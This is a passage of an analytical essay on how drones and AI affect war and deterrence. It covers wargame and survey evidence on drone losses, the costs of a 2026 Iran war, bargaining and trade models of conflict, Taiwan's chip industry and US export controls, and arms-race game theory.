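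The public also seems to care about whether an attack will work. In a 2014 poll, when the United States was considering strikes on the Islamic State, a large share of Americans preferred weapons that put no pilots at risk, but an even larger share wanted to use piloted aircraft as well.

### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

Even if drones lead to more military incidents, each incident may be less likely to turn into a war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

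*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether people respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, had 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two fictional countries, one of them an American ally. In every game, the other country used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Four teams were told they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three were told they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people in it.

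All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike in retaliation, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing to strike would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. One team that lost a drone considered recovering the wreckage, but only if it was easy.

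The teams' discussions help explain the gap. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill for it, and one officer concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Players who had lost a crew talked a great deal about the dead and little about the price of the aircraft.

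Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to bombing the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. So people seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even when nobody dies.

These results are evidence against Gartzke's worry that small clashes between machines will escalate, and against a common assumption in international relations theory that the world becomes less stable when technology makes fighting cheaper. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing.

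However, a rival that expects a mild response may shoot down more drones, and Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. If, hypothetically, the loss of a crewed aircraft led to serious escalation 30 percent of the time and the loss of a drone 5 percent of the time, drones would cause more escalations overall only if rivals shot them down more than six times as often. To know whether drones reduce escalation, we would need real figures for both risks and for how often rivals shoot down each type of aircraft. A state could also lose patience after repeated drone losses, which a game with a single shootdown cannot test.

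More importantly, the games examined how players respond to losing a drone, not to being hit by one. People whose relatives are killed by a missile have no reason to be less angry because the aircraft that fired it had no crew. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that reconnaissance by drone is safer than reconnaissance by crewed aircraft, but they provide much less evidence about armed drones that kill people on the other side.

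### How militants responded to drone strikes in Pakistan

America's long drone campaign in Pakistan is the best-studied case of one-sided automated war. *The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) found that strikes that killed militants were followed by more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no detectable effect on terrorism, which counts against the popular idea that drones create terrorists mainly by killing innocent people.

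Gartzke and Walsh think drones made the countryside dangerous for the militants, who shifted their operations to cities. They did not know the ground there, the government was stronger, and civilians were easier to attack than soldiers or police. This supports Gartzke's prediction that automation will lead to more attacks on civilians, although these militants were escaping the drones rather than trying to hurt the country that flew them, and the people they killed were mostly Pakistani.

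Another study, *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same campaign. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the area it covered. That area had around 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme, so violence there fell by roughly half or more.

Both findings could be true, since attacks could fall in the tribal areas where the drones operated and rise in the cities. Whether the campaign saved lives overall would then depend on which change was larger. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* studies 18 countries with armed drones and finds that they experienced significantly less terrorism between 2001 and 2019 once they had drone programmes. But it counts terrorism in the countries that own the drones, so if American strikes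 led to bombings in Karachi, those bombings would not appear in the American figures.

### What the Iran war has cost

The 2026 war with Iran is a good test of whether a country with advanced weapons can fight cheaply. The United States relied on AI to find targets and on missiles and drones to hit many of them, and its ground forces did not invade. But it is not a robot war, since the United States also sent more than 50,000 troops, dozens of squadrons of piloted aircraft and more than two dozen warships.

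The United States has lost few lives in the war. By the end of July, Iran and its allies had killed 11 American service members and another seven had died in accidents and other non-hostile incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *$22.3 billion spent in 4 months*. More than 400 had been wounded. MilitarySpend's *Iran War Casualties* (2026), an online tracker, estimated that between 9,047 and 18,371 people had been killed on all sides by October 9, including 21 to 23 Americans. The total is uncertain, but at either end of that range Americans were fewer than 1 in 300 of the dead.

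Some of the saving came directly from using drones. The United States had lost 30 MQ-9 drones by the end of June, according to The Tribune's *US military campaign against Iran costs USD 33 billion*. They were worth $20 million to $40 million each, or $600 million to $1.2 billion in total, but had no crew to rescue. When a pilot went down, the military had to send a rescue mission, and during one such mission it also lost an A-10 attack aircraft to enemy damage.

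The war has been much more expensive in money. Hindustan Times' *America’s arsenal laid bare by Iran war* reports how many of its most important missiles the United States fired in the 38 days before the April truce:

| Missile | Approximate price | Number fired | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM-ER, a stealthy cruise missile | $1.1 million | 1,100 | $1.2 billion |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | $3.6 million | 1,000 | $3.6 billion |
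| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 1,200 | $4.8 billion |

These three types of missile alone cost about $9.6 billion. Two independent groups put the total cost of the 38 days at between $28 billion and $35 billion. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in that period, so each target cost an average of $2.2 million to $2.7 million, or 60 to 80 times the price of a LUCAS drone. Unlike the price of a single weapon, this average includes air defence, fuel and the other costs of sustaining the campaign.

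Spending continued after the heavy bombing stopped. The war had cost $43.6 billion by September 3, according to The Standard's *Pentagon estimates Iran war cost at US$43.6 billion through early September*, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion a month. At that rate, a year of blockade and occasional strikes would cost about as much as the original 38 days. The October total of about $47 billion included more than $6 billion for replacing equipment, but Arab News' *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* notes that it did not clearly include repairs to American bases, where Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings.

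The United States can afford the total, which is about 4 percent of the $1.1 trillion defence bill that House appropriators approved for 2027, but the missiles are harder to replace than the money. The United States fired about twice as many Patriots in 38 days as it had produced in 2025, and about ten times as many Tomahawks as it normally buys in a year. Rebuilding the stockpiles could take at least five years. The Pentagon also took weapons from its forces in Europe and Asia to fight Iran, which left the United States less ready for another war.

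The course of the war fits Gartzke's prediction that cheap fighting drags on. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* reports that President Trump had expected the war to last a few weeks, but more than nine months later the two sides were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz. A preliminary peace deal in June collapsed within weeks. Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026) reports that in December Iran's foreign minister admitted sanctions had been costly but described this as the price of independence. Gartzke expects a weaker but more determined state to behave this way, although long wars were also common before drones existed.

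Iran has also attacked targets away from the battlefield, including embassies and data centres, and has disrupted shipping through the strait, which raises fuel prices for everyone. Oil cost just over $95 a barrel on November 30. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 276* reports that a senior Iranian official threatened to strike data centres and other economic infrastructure if American attacks resumed. Iran's attacks on these targets are aimed more at the economy than at killing civilians, so they support only part of Gartzke's prediction. Iran could also still reach American soldiers, and killed several of them at or near their bases.

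The war is unpopular in the United States even though few Americans have died in it, which counts against the idea that voters will tolerate any war that spares their own soldiers. Sauer and Schörnig may be right that low casualties make a war easier to start, but its cost and fuel prices can still turn the public against it later.

### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

In Ukraine both sides have huge numbers of drones, but casualties have been extremely high. Britain's defence ministry estimated in June 2025 that about a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded since the invasion. Ukraine has lost fewer soldiers, but from a much smaller population.

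The number of drones grew enormously over the same period. *Ghost in the Machine*, an article on the role of people in automated war, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month in 2023. By 2025 Ukraine was producing more than 400,000 a month. If each cost $500, a year's production would cost about $2.5 billion. Russia, by comparison, had spent more than $200 billion on the war by early 2025. Each drone is cheap, but both sides use drones in addition to soldiers, artillery and armour, and a cheap weapon that kills effectively increases the other side's losses.

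*Ghost in the Machine* argues that wars fought with machines will be easier to start and harder to finish, and that evenly matched opponents will still end up needing large numbers of people. Russia invaded Ukraine with only about 150,000 troops, a quarter of the number the Soviet Union used in 1968 to occupy Czechoslovakia, a far smaller country. It then had to find hundreds of thousands more soldiers as the war went on. But drones did not yet dominate the battlefield when Russia sent too few troops, so the case is better evidence of overconfidence than of the effects of automation.

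The war also complicates Gartzke's explanation for attacks on civilians. Russia has repeatedly fired missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities while hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were within reach at the front. One attack around the start of 2024 killed dozens of people and damaged a maternity hospital. Armies evidently attack cities even when they still have human targets on the battlefield, and long-range drones that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars let them do it every night.

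## How deterrence and economic ties work together

A state considering an attack weighs more than the deaths of its own soldiers. The attack might also fail, provoke retaliation, or end trade that its civilian economy relies on. AI could change each of these risks, and the changes need not all make war more likely.

### Denial, punishment and lost trade

A defender can deter an attack by convincing the attacker that it would not achieve its aims (deterrence by denial) or that retaliation would outweigh any gains (deterrence by punishment). Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, notes that both require the defender to know what the adversary wants, to threaten something that makes the attack unattractive, and to be believed.

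War also costs an attacker trade, even if the defender never threatens or carries out retaliation, because ships avoid war zones and customers find other suppliers. But the defender loses trade too and can't limit the losses to the attacker.

In the bargaining example, A holds 0.4 of the disputed province. It would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and lose a = 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 to it. If A would also lose trade worth t in the same units, it gains from attacking only if p − a − t is more than 0.4.

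| Change | Value of war to A | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Denial: B's defences cut p to 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | No |
| Punishment: retaliation raises a to 0.25 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 | No |
| Trade: A would lose 0.15 | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.35 | No |
| A little of each: p = 0.55, a = 0.12, t = 0.05 | 0.55 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.38 | No |

None of the three changes in the last row would be enough without the others. Trade that looks too small to prevent a war can still help prevent one if the defences are nearly strong enough to deter an attack.

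Trade can also prevent a war that would start because A misjudges B. In an earlier example, A thought there was a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. A demanded 0.9 and accepted a 40 percent risk of war. Suppose war would now also cost each side 0.1 in trade. B would accept a demand for 0.8 in either case, and a demand for everything if its costs were high. War would leave A with 0.4. Demanding everything would therefore give A an expected 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.76. This is less than the 0.8 that A can get without risking war, so A demands 0.8 and B accepts.

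However, B is left with 0.2, less than the 0.3 it would have expected from fighting if its costs were low and it had no trade to lose. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a broader version of this problem, which the political scientist James Morrow and others have raised. If trade makes one state reluctant to fight, its rival may push harder, so the overall effect on the risk of war is uncertain. Trade gives little protection to a state that would lose much more of it than its rival would.

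### What AI does to each part of the model

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) examines how AI might change power, costs, demands and uncertainty in the bargaining model. He finds that nobody can predict the effect on peace, even if AI makes armed forces fight better.

If AI makes A more powerful and B knows it, B should concede more. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.85. A now needs at least 0.75 to accept peace, and B should be willing to settle for as little as 0.05. Lindsay therefore expects war to become less likely and coercion more successful when everyone can see the gain in power. But if B does not know about the improvement, it will still insist on 0.3. The two minimums then add up to 1.05, so no deal can satisfy both.

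If war brings smaller losses for both sides, the bargaining range (the set of settlements both prefer to fighting) shrinks. But if AI lets one state destroy another's forces with few losses of its own, the other has more to fear from war, and the range can widen. Lindsay doubts that losses will be small in practice, citing the war of attrition in Ukraine.

AI also gives states more to make demands about, because access to chips, data and skilled people now affects military power. Lindsay gives the example that Taiwan might become more important to the United States because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips. The model measures the damage from war relative to the value of the stake, so disputes over more valuable things are more dangerous. If the province became twice as valuable and the damage from war stayed the same, the damage to each side would fall from 0.1 to 0.05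 of the province's value, and the bargaining range would be half as wide.

Finally, AI may increase uncertainty. Lindsay expects battles between automated forces to be chaotic, so even a government that knows exactly what it has built may not know its chance of winning.

He concludes that a state cannot have the most power, the lowest costs, the most influence and the least uncertainty all at once. It will probably have to accept a greater risk of war to gain influence, or give up some influence to gain stability. The model doesn't establish which a government should prefer, but it does allow a more definite prediction about one kind of weapon.

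### Weapons that work only while they are secret

Suppose B has an AI system that can mislead A's drones, which would cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45. If A knew this, it would expect 0.35 from war and would not attack. Since it doesn't know, it expects 0.5 and attacks, though the system could still help B win the war. B could reveal the system to deter A, but if the system exploits a flaw in A's software, A will fix the flaw and its chance of winning will return to 0.6.

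Lindsay gives this as one reason deterrence is not very useful in cyber operations, which rely on flaws the victim has not found. Many plans for military AI also depend on surprise. Large stocks of drones and interceptors are better deterrents because an opponent can count them and may still need years to respond.

A state can sometimes reveal a general ability while hiding the details. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. A foreign government could conclude that its own systems were probably vulnerable too, without learning where the flaws were.

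The announcement also helped defenders. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, which it expected others to match within 6 to 18 months. A vague and temporary threat gives an opponent a reason to act quickly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, worries that such news will provoke China instead of deterring it, because China might decide to act before the United States can use its advantage.

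### Whether cheap threats are credible

Deterrence theorists have long held that a threat is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany who could not have won a ground war against the Soviet Union. An invasion would have killed them and drawn the United States into the war.

Like Gartzke, Lindsay thinks that armed forces made up of machines cannot send this kind of signal. A state might use drones because it cares deeply about a dispute and they work best, or because it barely cares and is unwilling to lose anyone. The target sees the same drones in both cases, so it has reason to doubt that the state would make a real sacrifice.

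Zegart argues that threats that are cheap to carry out can be more believable than expensive ones. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a war, but not that it will keep fighting for years. In 2014, it cost about $2.1 million a year to keep one American service member in Afghanistan. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million to buy, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and put no pilot at risk. A threat to keep sending drones is credible because the government loses little by carrying it out.

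To test this, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at the US National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that expensive threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. She thinks drones can show resolve because a state can keep using them in a long war, be confident of hitting the people it wants to punish, and impose much larger losses than it suffers.

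The survey is useful because it asked people who might advise a government under threat, but they answered as students and not in a crisis. Foreign officers at American military colleges probably come mostly from friendly countries, so their views may not match those of America's opponents. Zegart also limits her claim to states with armed drones that face states without them, and she has in mind future drones that could survive modern air defences. When she published the survey, she was on the board of Kratos, a company that makes military drones.

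The 2026 war is only an indirect test of her claim because Iran has its own drones, but the war's continuing expense suggests long campaigns are not always cheap to sustain. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a better example of a cheap threat that worked. Ferguson notes that Iran closed the strait mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and some mines. Shipping companies believed those threats, but they also had little reason to doubt the resolve of a government fighting for its survival.

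Lindsay and Zegart could both be right, because they address different things the target needs to know. If A loses almost nothing by launching drone strikes, B should expect them to continue, as Zegart says. But B learns very little from them about whether A would do something that involved greater losses, as Lindsay says. Suppose B has seized land worth 0.2, and A's drones can do at most 0.05 of damage. B can fully believe the threat and still keep the land, because only an invasion would make it leave. If the drones could do 0.3 of damage, B should give the land back, however little A cares about it. Threats that A can carry out with little loss are therefore sufficient only when the drones alone can do enough damage.

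Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, describe another way to show resolve cheaply. Normally a determined state must spend so much on exercises or mobilisation that a less determined one would not copy it. In their model, the state instead adopts a binding rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which signal it will send depending on how determined it turns out to be. The signals then only have to look different, so the cheapest one will do. If the state will probably be determined, it can save money by adopting a rule under which only an undetermined government spends anything, so that doing nothing, rather than spending, shows resolve.

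Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. This would be very difficult in practice, because the system would have to measure whether a government was willing to fight, its leaders would have to be unable to override it, and the adversary would have to know both. They cite America's DEFCON alert levels as one example of a step in this direction, but leaders still decide which level to declare.

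Automation could also make a threat credible by taking away a leader's ability to back down. *Out of the Loop* (2025) used survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, and found that explicit nuclear threats could be more credible if an automated launch system would carry them out, but only in limited circumstances. If leaders can't stop a launch, however, a false alarm could also lead to nuclear war.

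### How much lost trade adds to the cost of war

Trade can deter war only if war interrupts it. Thoenig reviews the evidence, including a study by Glick and Taylor that covers 1870 to 1997. They found that trade between countries at war fell by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 percent. Trade took about ten years to recover after the fighting ended. Another study, which covered the period since 1950 and included smaller clashes, found that trade between opponents fell by only 38 percent and trade with other countries did not change.

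Glick and Taylor also estimated how much lost trade adds to the cost of a war, and Thoenig believes theirs is the only such estimate. For the average country that fought in the Second World War, the war's other costs equaled a permanent loss of 6.6 percent of GDP, and lost trade added another 2.5 percent. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 2.5 percent would be $750 billion a year, about 16 times what the Iran war had cost the Pentagon by mid-October.

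But even a large loss of trade may be small compared with the other costs of a major war. In the Second World War, lost trade raised the total cost of the war by a bit more than a third. If fighting costs A 0.1 and lost trade adds 0.038, the value of war falls from 0.5 to about 0.46, and A would still attack because it holds only 0.4. At this ratio, trade affects only decisions that are already close. A modern war could do more economic damage because production now depends on parts from many countries, but Glick and Taylor's method is too old to capture this well.

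Trade with Ukraine did not prevent Russia's first invasion, and the two countries kept trading afterward. Russia bought 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports in 2012 and 9.9 percent in 2016, after it had seized Crimea. Its share of Ukraine's imports fell from 32.4 percent to 13.1 percent, but it remained Ukraine's largest trading partner. By the time Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, the two countries had much less trade to lose.

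Thoenig sees a dilemma for any government with a dangerous neighbour. Buying from other countries instead reduces the damage if war comes, but it also removes a reason for both sides to avoid war. In his model, peace tends to become more likely as a country imports more from its rival and less likely as it imports more from everyone else. Each country may be wise to diversify, even though this is more dangerous for both.

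### Future trade and the power to cut it off

A government deciding whether to fight should care about the trade it expects in the future rather than its current trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade supports peace only when states do not fear their partners will cut them off.

Suppose A's trade with B is worth 0.15 to A. Peace is then worth 0.55, the trade plus A's 0.4 share of the province, and war is worth 0.5. If A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will soon end the trade anyway, the expected value of peace falls below 0.5 and A does better by attacking. Current trade would be the same whether or not A expected it to end, so no one could detect the danger from trade statistics.

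Monteiro and Debs think this argument needs to explain why a state would expect its trade to get worse. Their explanation is that the two states have unequal power. In their model, a weaker state invests in its economy but needs resources that a stronger state controls. The stronger state then uses tariffs or sanctions to take part of what the weaker state produces. The weaker state can bargain for only about as much as it could expect to get from a war.

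Suppose that investing an amount I produces 20√I a year. If the weaker state could keep everything, it would invest 100 and produce 200, a net gain of 100. If it has only a 25% chance of winning a war, it can expect to keep only about a quarter of its output, so it invests 6.25 and produces 50. The two countries' combined net gain is then 43.75, about 56 a year less than it could be. The stronger state might like to promise to take less, but nothing would stop it from taking more once the weaker state had invested.

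This is a commitment problem, but it differs from the usual one because peace is wasteful. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, war can become rational when the yearly waste exceeds the war's yearly cost to both states. The waste is greater when one state is weak. If the weaker state had an even chance of winning, it would invest 25 and produce 100, and the waste would fall from 56 to 25. Monteiro and Debs use this to explain why weak states sometimes start wars they will probably lose, even when waiting would make them stronger.

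The main example is Japan in 1941. Its economy had grown from 15 percent the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, but it bought much of its oil from the United States. On July 24, Japan began moving into Southeast Asia to secure oil and other resources, and the next day the United States stopped selling it oil. Japanese leaders concluded that they could either accept economic decline or fight a much stronger country, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

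The example fits the theory only partly. The United States imposed the embargo in response to Japan's conquests, so Japan might have kept its oil supply if it had stopped expanding. Other historians and political scientists blame Japanese overconfidence, and Monteiro and Debs accept that the war had several causes. But the case shows that a threat to cut off trade can backfire, because the embargo meant to restrain Japan also removed much of what Japan would have lost by going to war.

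Monteiro and Debs expect the danger to be smaller when institutions such as the World Trade Organization discourage states from singling out one country, or when the weaker state controls many resources itself. China is much less exposed than Japan was, partly because it dominates the supply of rare earths. Advanced chips are the clearest exception. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to tighten its chip controls and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. In Monteiro and Debs's model, holding back a weaker state's growth in this way can give the weaker state a reason to fight.

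### Taiwan's chip industry as a shield and a prize

Taiwan makes nearly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *India must increase investment in research and development*. Its companies also assemble about 90 percent of AI servers, according to a column on Taiwan's importance to America in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. People who call this industry a "silicon shield" argue that China would lose too much by invading and that countries that need the chips might defend Taiwan.

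In an interview reported in NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃*, former TSMC research director Konrad Young said the company dislikes the term "silicon shield" because a shield is usually the first thing an enemy attacks. He doubts that other countries would go to war for chips alone, although Taiwan's position off the Chinese coast gives its allies other reasons to help.

Taiwan's chip industry gives China both a reason to invade, since it might capture the plants, and a reason not to, since it would lose access to chips it now buys. Let G be the value to China of the plants in working order, r the share of that value that would survive an invasion, p China's chance of success, and L the value of the chips it could no longer buy. The industry makes an attack more attractive only when p × r × G is greater than L. For example, if p = 0.5, r = 0.2, G = 40 and L = 15, the plants add 4 to China's expected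 gains and 15 to its losses, so they make an attack less attractive. The share that would survive is probably low because the plants depend on foreign machines, parts and chemicals.

Export controls weaken this protection. If China already can't buy most of the chips, L might fall from 15 to 3, and the plants would then attract an attack instead of deterring one. G would probably rise too, since capturing the plants would be one of the few ways to get the best chips.

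China might even gain from an invasion that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants, if it cared mainly about its position relative to the United States. Anthropic estimates that stricter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Most of that advantage depends on Taiwanese chips, so the United States would have much more to lose than China.

American policy on these controls changed direction more than once in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products to China case by case, after refusing almost all of them before. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that sellers must show there is enough supply for American customers and have the chips tested in the United States before export. Nvidia's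 best chips, which were about 18 months ahead of the H200, remained off limits.

By the autumn, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the same department then announced a rule on November 16 targeting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

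Chip exporters now need a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

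China is also choosing to depend less on American technology. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) cites reports from January that Chinese officials would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. TSMC makes the H200, so buying it gives China a little more to lose from a war over Taiwan. But China can't be sure of getting more chips next year, and according to Copeland's argument, trade does little to keep the peace if the buyer doesn't expect it to last.

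Taiwan depends on China too. The motors in TSMC's machines use rare-earth magnets, which are subject to China's export controls. TechCentral.ie's *TSMC wants to modify factory equipment* reports that the company is in early talks with suppliers about motors without rare earths. Taiwan plans to open a pilot plant within three years that would cover about half of its needs. Until then, China could disrupt chip production without using military force.

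TSMC's new plants in Arizona make the United States less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. They could weaken deterrence, because the United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips, or strengthen it, because the United States would lose less by fighting. Young worries about a more extreme possibility, in which the United States destroys TSMC's plants in Taiwan during an invasion and relies on those in Arizona.

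A threat to destroy the plants might deter China from trying to capture them, since they would be worthless once destroyed. Ferguson thinks such threats "ring hollow" because America's lead in AI depends on the same plants. This objection is strong while the plants still supply American customers. If China had already captured them and cut off those customers, the United States would lose much less by destroying them, so the threat would be more believable.

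China may therefore do better by avoiding an outright invasion. Ferguson describes a scenario from the analyst Eyck Freymann in which China claims the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dares the United States to resist. The plants would keep running and most trade could continue. No single step would clearly justify destroying the industry or fighting a major war, so threats meant to deter an invasion would be much less useful.

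### What nuclear weapons leave for trade to explain

Between two nuclear powers, lost trade may be too small to affect the decision to go to war. Suppose A thinks a war would carry a 5 percent risk of a nuclear exchange, and that an exchange would do it harm equal to 20 times the value of the province. This lowers the value of war by 0.05 × 20, or 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. A would not attack, whether or not it also stood to lose 0.15 in trade.

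Nuclear weapons make it hard to know how much trade has contributed to peace between the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, yet they avoided fighting each other directly. Thoenig shows that world trade grew after 1945 while conflicts between states became less frequent, but nuclear weapons arrived at the same time. Trade then grew dramatically after 1990, but conflict did not clearly fall further.

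Trade has more influence when nuclear threats are hard to believe. Ferguson credits Henry Kissinger with identifying this weakness in 1957, when Kissinger argued that threatening all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. If A put the risk of a nuclear exchange at only 0.3 percent, its expected loss would be 0.06 and war would be worth 0.44. Losing 0.05 in trade would then lower that to 0.39 and keep A from attacking.

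Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence there depends on whether the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend it. China might see a serious risk of nuclear war if it invaded, but almost none in a dispute over customs duties. In that dispute, the expected loss of trade could be one of the main things holding China back.

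## Why states arm even when war does not pay

States can still have reason to arm when trade or nuclear weapons make attacking a rival pointless. In the bargaining model, a state that arms can get a better settlement without going to war. Its rival then has reason to arm too, and both can end up poorer even if neither ever wanted to fight.

### The arming game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one arms, it can extract concessions and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both arm, neither gains an advantage, and each is left with 2 after paying for its weapons. The table lists A's payoff first.

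| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by arming. The same is true for B, so both arm and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if neither armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody fights in any of the four outcomes, so making war less profitable doesn't solve the problem unless it also reduces what an armed state can extract from an unarmed one.

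States can do better if they play the game every year. Each can promise not to arm unless the other does, and then to arm permanently. A state that breaks this promise and is caught after a year gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year, so keeping the promise is worthwhile for a state that values each year at least half as much as the year before.

The longer cheating goes undiscovered, the longer the cheat collects 4. A state that values each year at 90 percent of the one before would still keep its promise if discovery took six years, but not if it took seven. Six years is long enough to notice a new fleet, but a government might never notice new software. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that the conditions for this kind of cooperation fail in AI development. A state that expects someone to win the AI race permanently within a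 few years also has less reason to fear later punishment.

### The security dilemma

In this game each state would most like to be the only one with weapons. But arms competition can also begin between states that only want to be safe. Suppose arming alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, so both states like mutual restraint best. Holding back while the other arms is still worth only 1. A should then arm if it thinks the chance that B will arm is greater than one in three. B sees A's weapons, becomes more suspicious and arms as well.

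A state that tries to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and their response makes it less safe in turn. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 and thought the problem was worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike. Much military AI can serve both purposes, since software that finds an invader's tanks can also find the tanks defending a neighbour.

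International anarchy is the lack of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. In a 2018 article, Fearon argued that its main cost may be arming rather than fighting. States can usually avoid war by bargaining, but they need weapons to get good terms, and they pay for those weapons every year.

A rough comparison shows how large the cost of arming can be. American defence spending is 3.22 percent of GDP. By Glick and Taylor's estimates, the Second World War cost the average country that fought in it as much as permanently losing about 9.1 percent of GDP, including lost trade. Spending 3.22 percent on defence forever therefore costs as much as a 35 percent chance of such a war. Not all of this spending is waste, because some of it may have prevented wars, and GDP is a poor measure of what war does to people. But counting only the wars that happened would leave out a very large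 loss.

### When the investment also earns money

Military AI might seem to escape the dilemma, because AI can also make money. Suppose this commercial return adds 1.5 to every payoff from arming. A state that arms alone now gets 5.5, and if both arm, each gets 3.5. Mutual restraint would give each only 3, so neither would want a treaty. Any commercial return above 1 has this effect, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI because they expect large returns.

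But the commercial return doesn't require weapons. If each state can earn it from civilian AI such as chatbots and office software, the 1.5 belongs in the unarmed payoffs too. Two unarmed states then get 4.5 each, and two armed states still get 3.5 each. A state that arms alone gets 5.5 and leaves its rival with 2.5. This is the original dilemma with 1.5 added to every payoff, so the commercial return gives states no added reason to arm. Mutual arming would be the better outcome only if the weapons themselves added more than 1 to each state's income, perhaps through civilian uses of military research.

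States may find it hard, however, to agree to build only civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most things they can do. They argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need large, specialised facilities that few civilian industries use.

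Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of rich markets. States could then keep the commercial benefits of AI and still check for weapons. But a government planning to cheat would leave off the watermark. Charles Ferguson argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that reliable verification is nearly impossible because software and training data are so easy to hide or falsify.

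### What the United States and China spend

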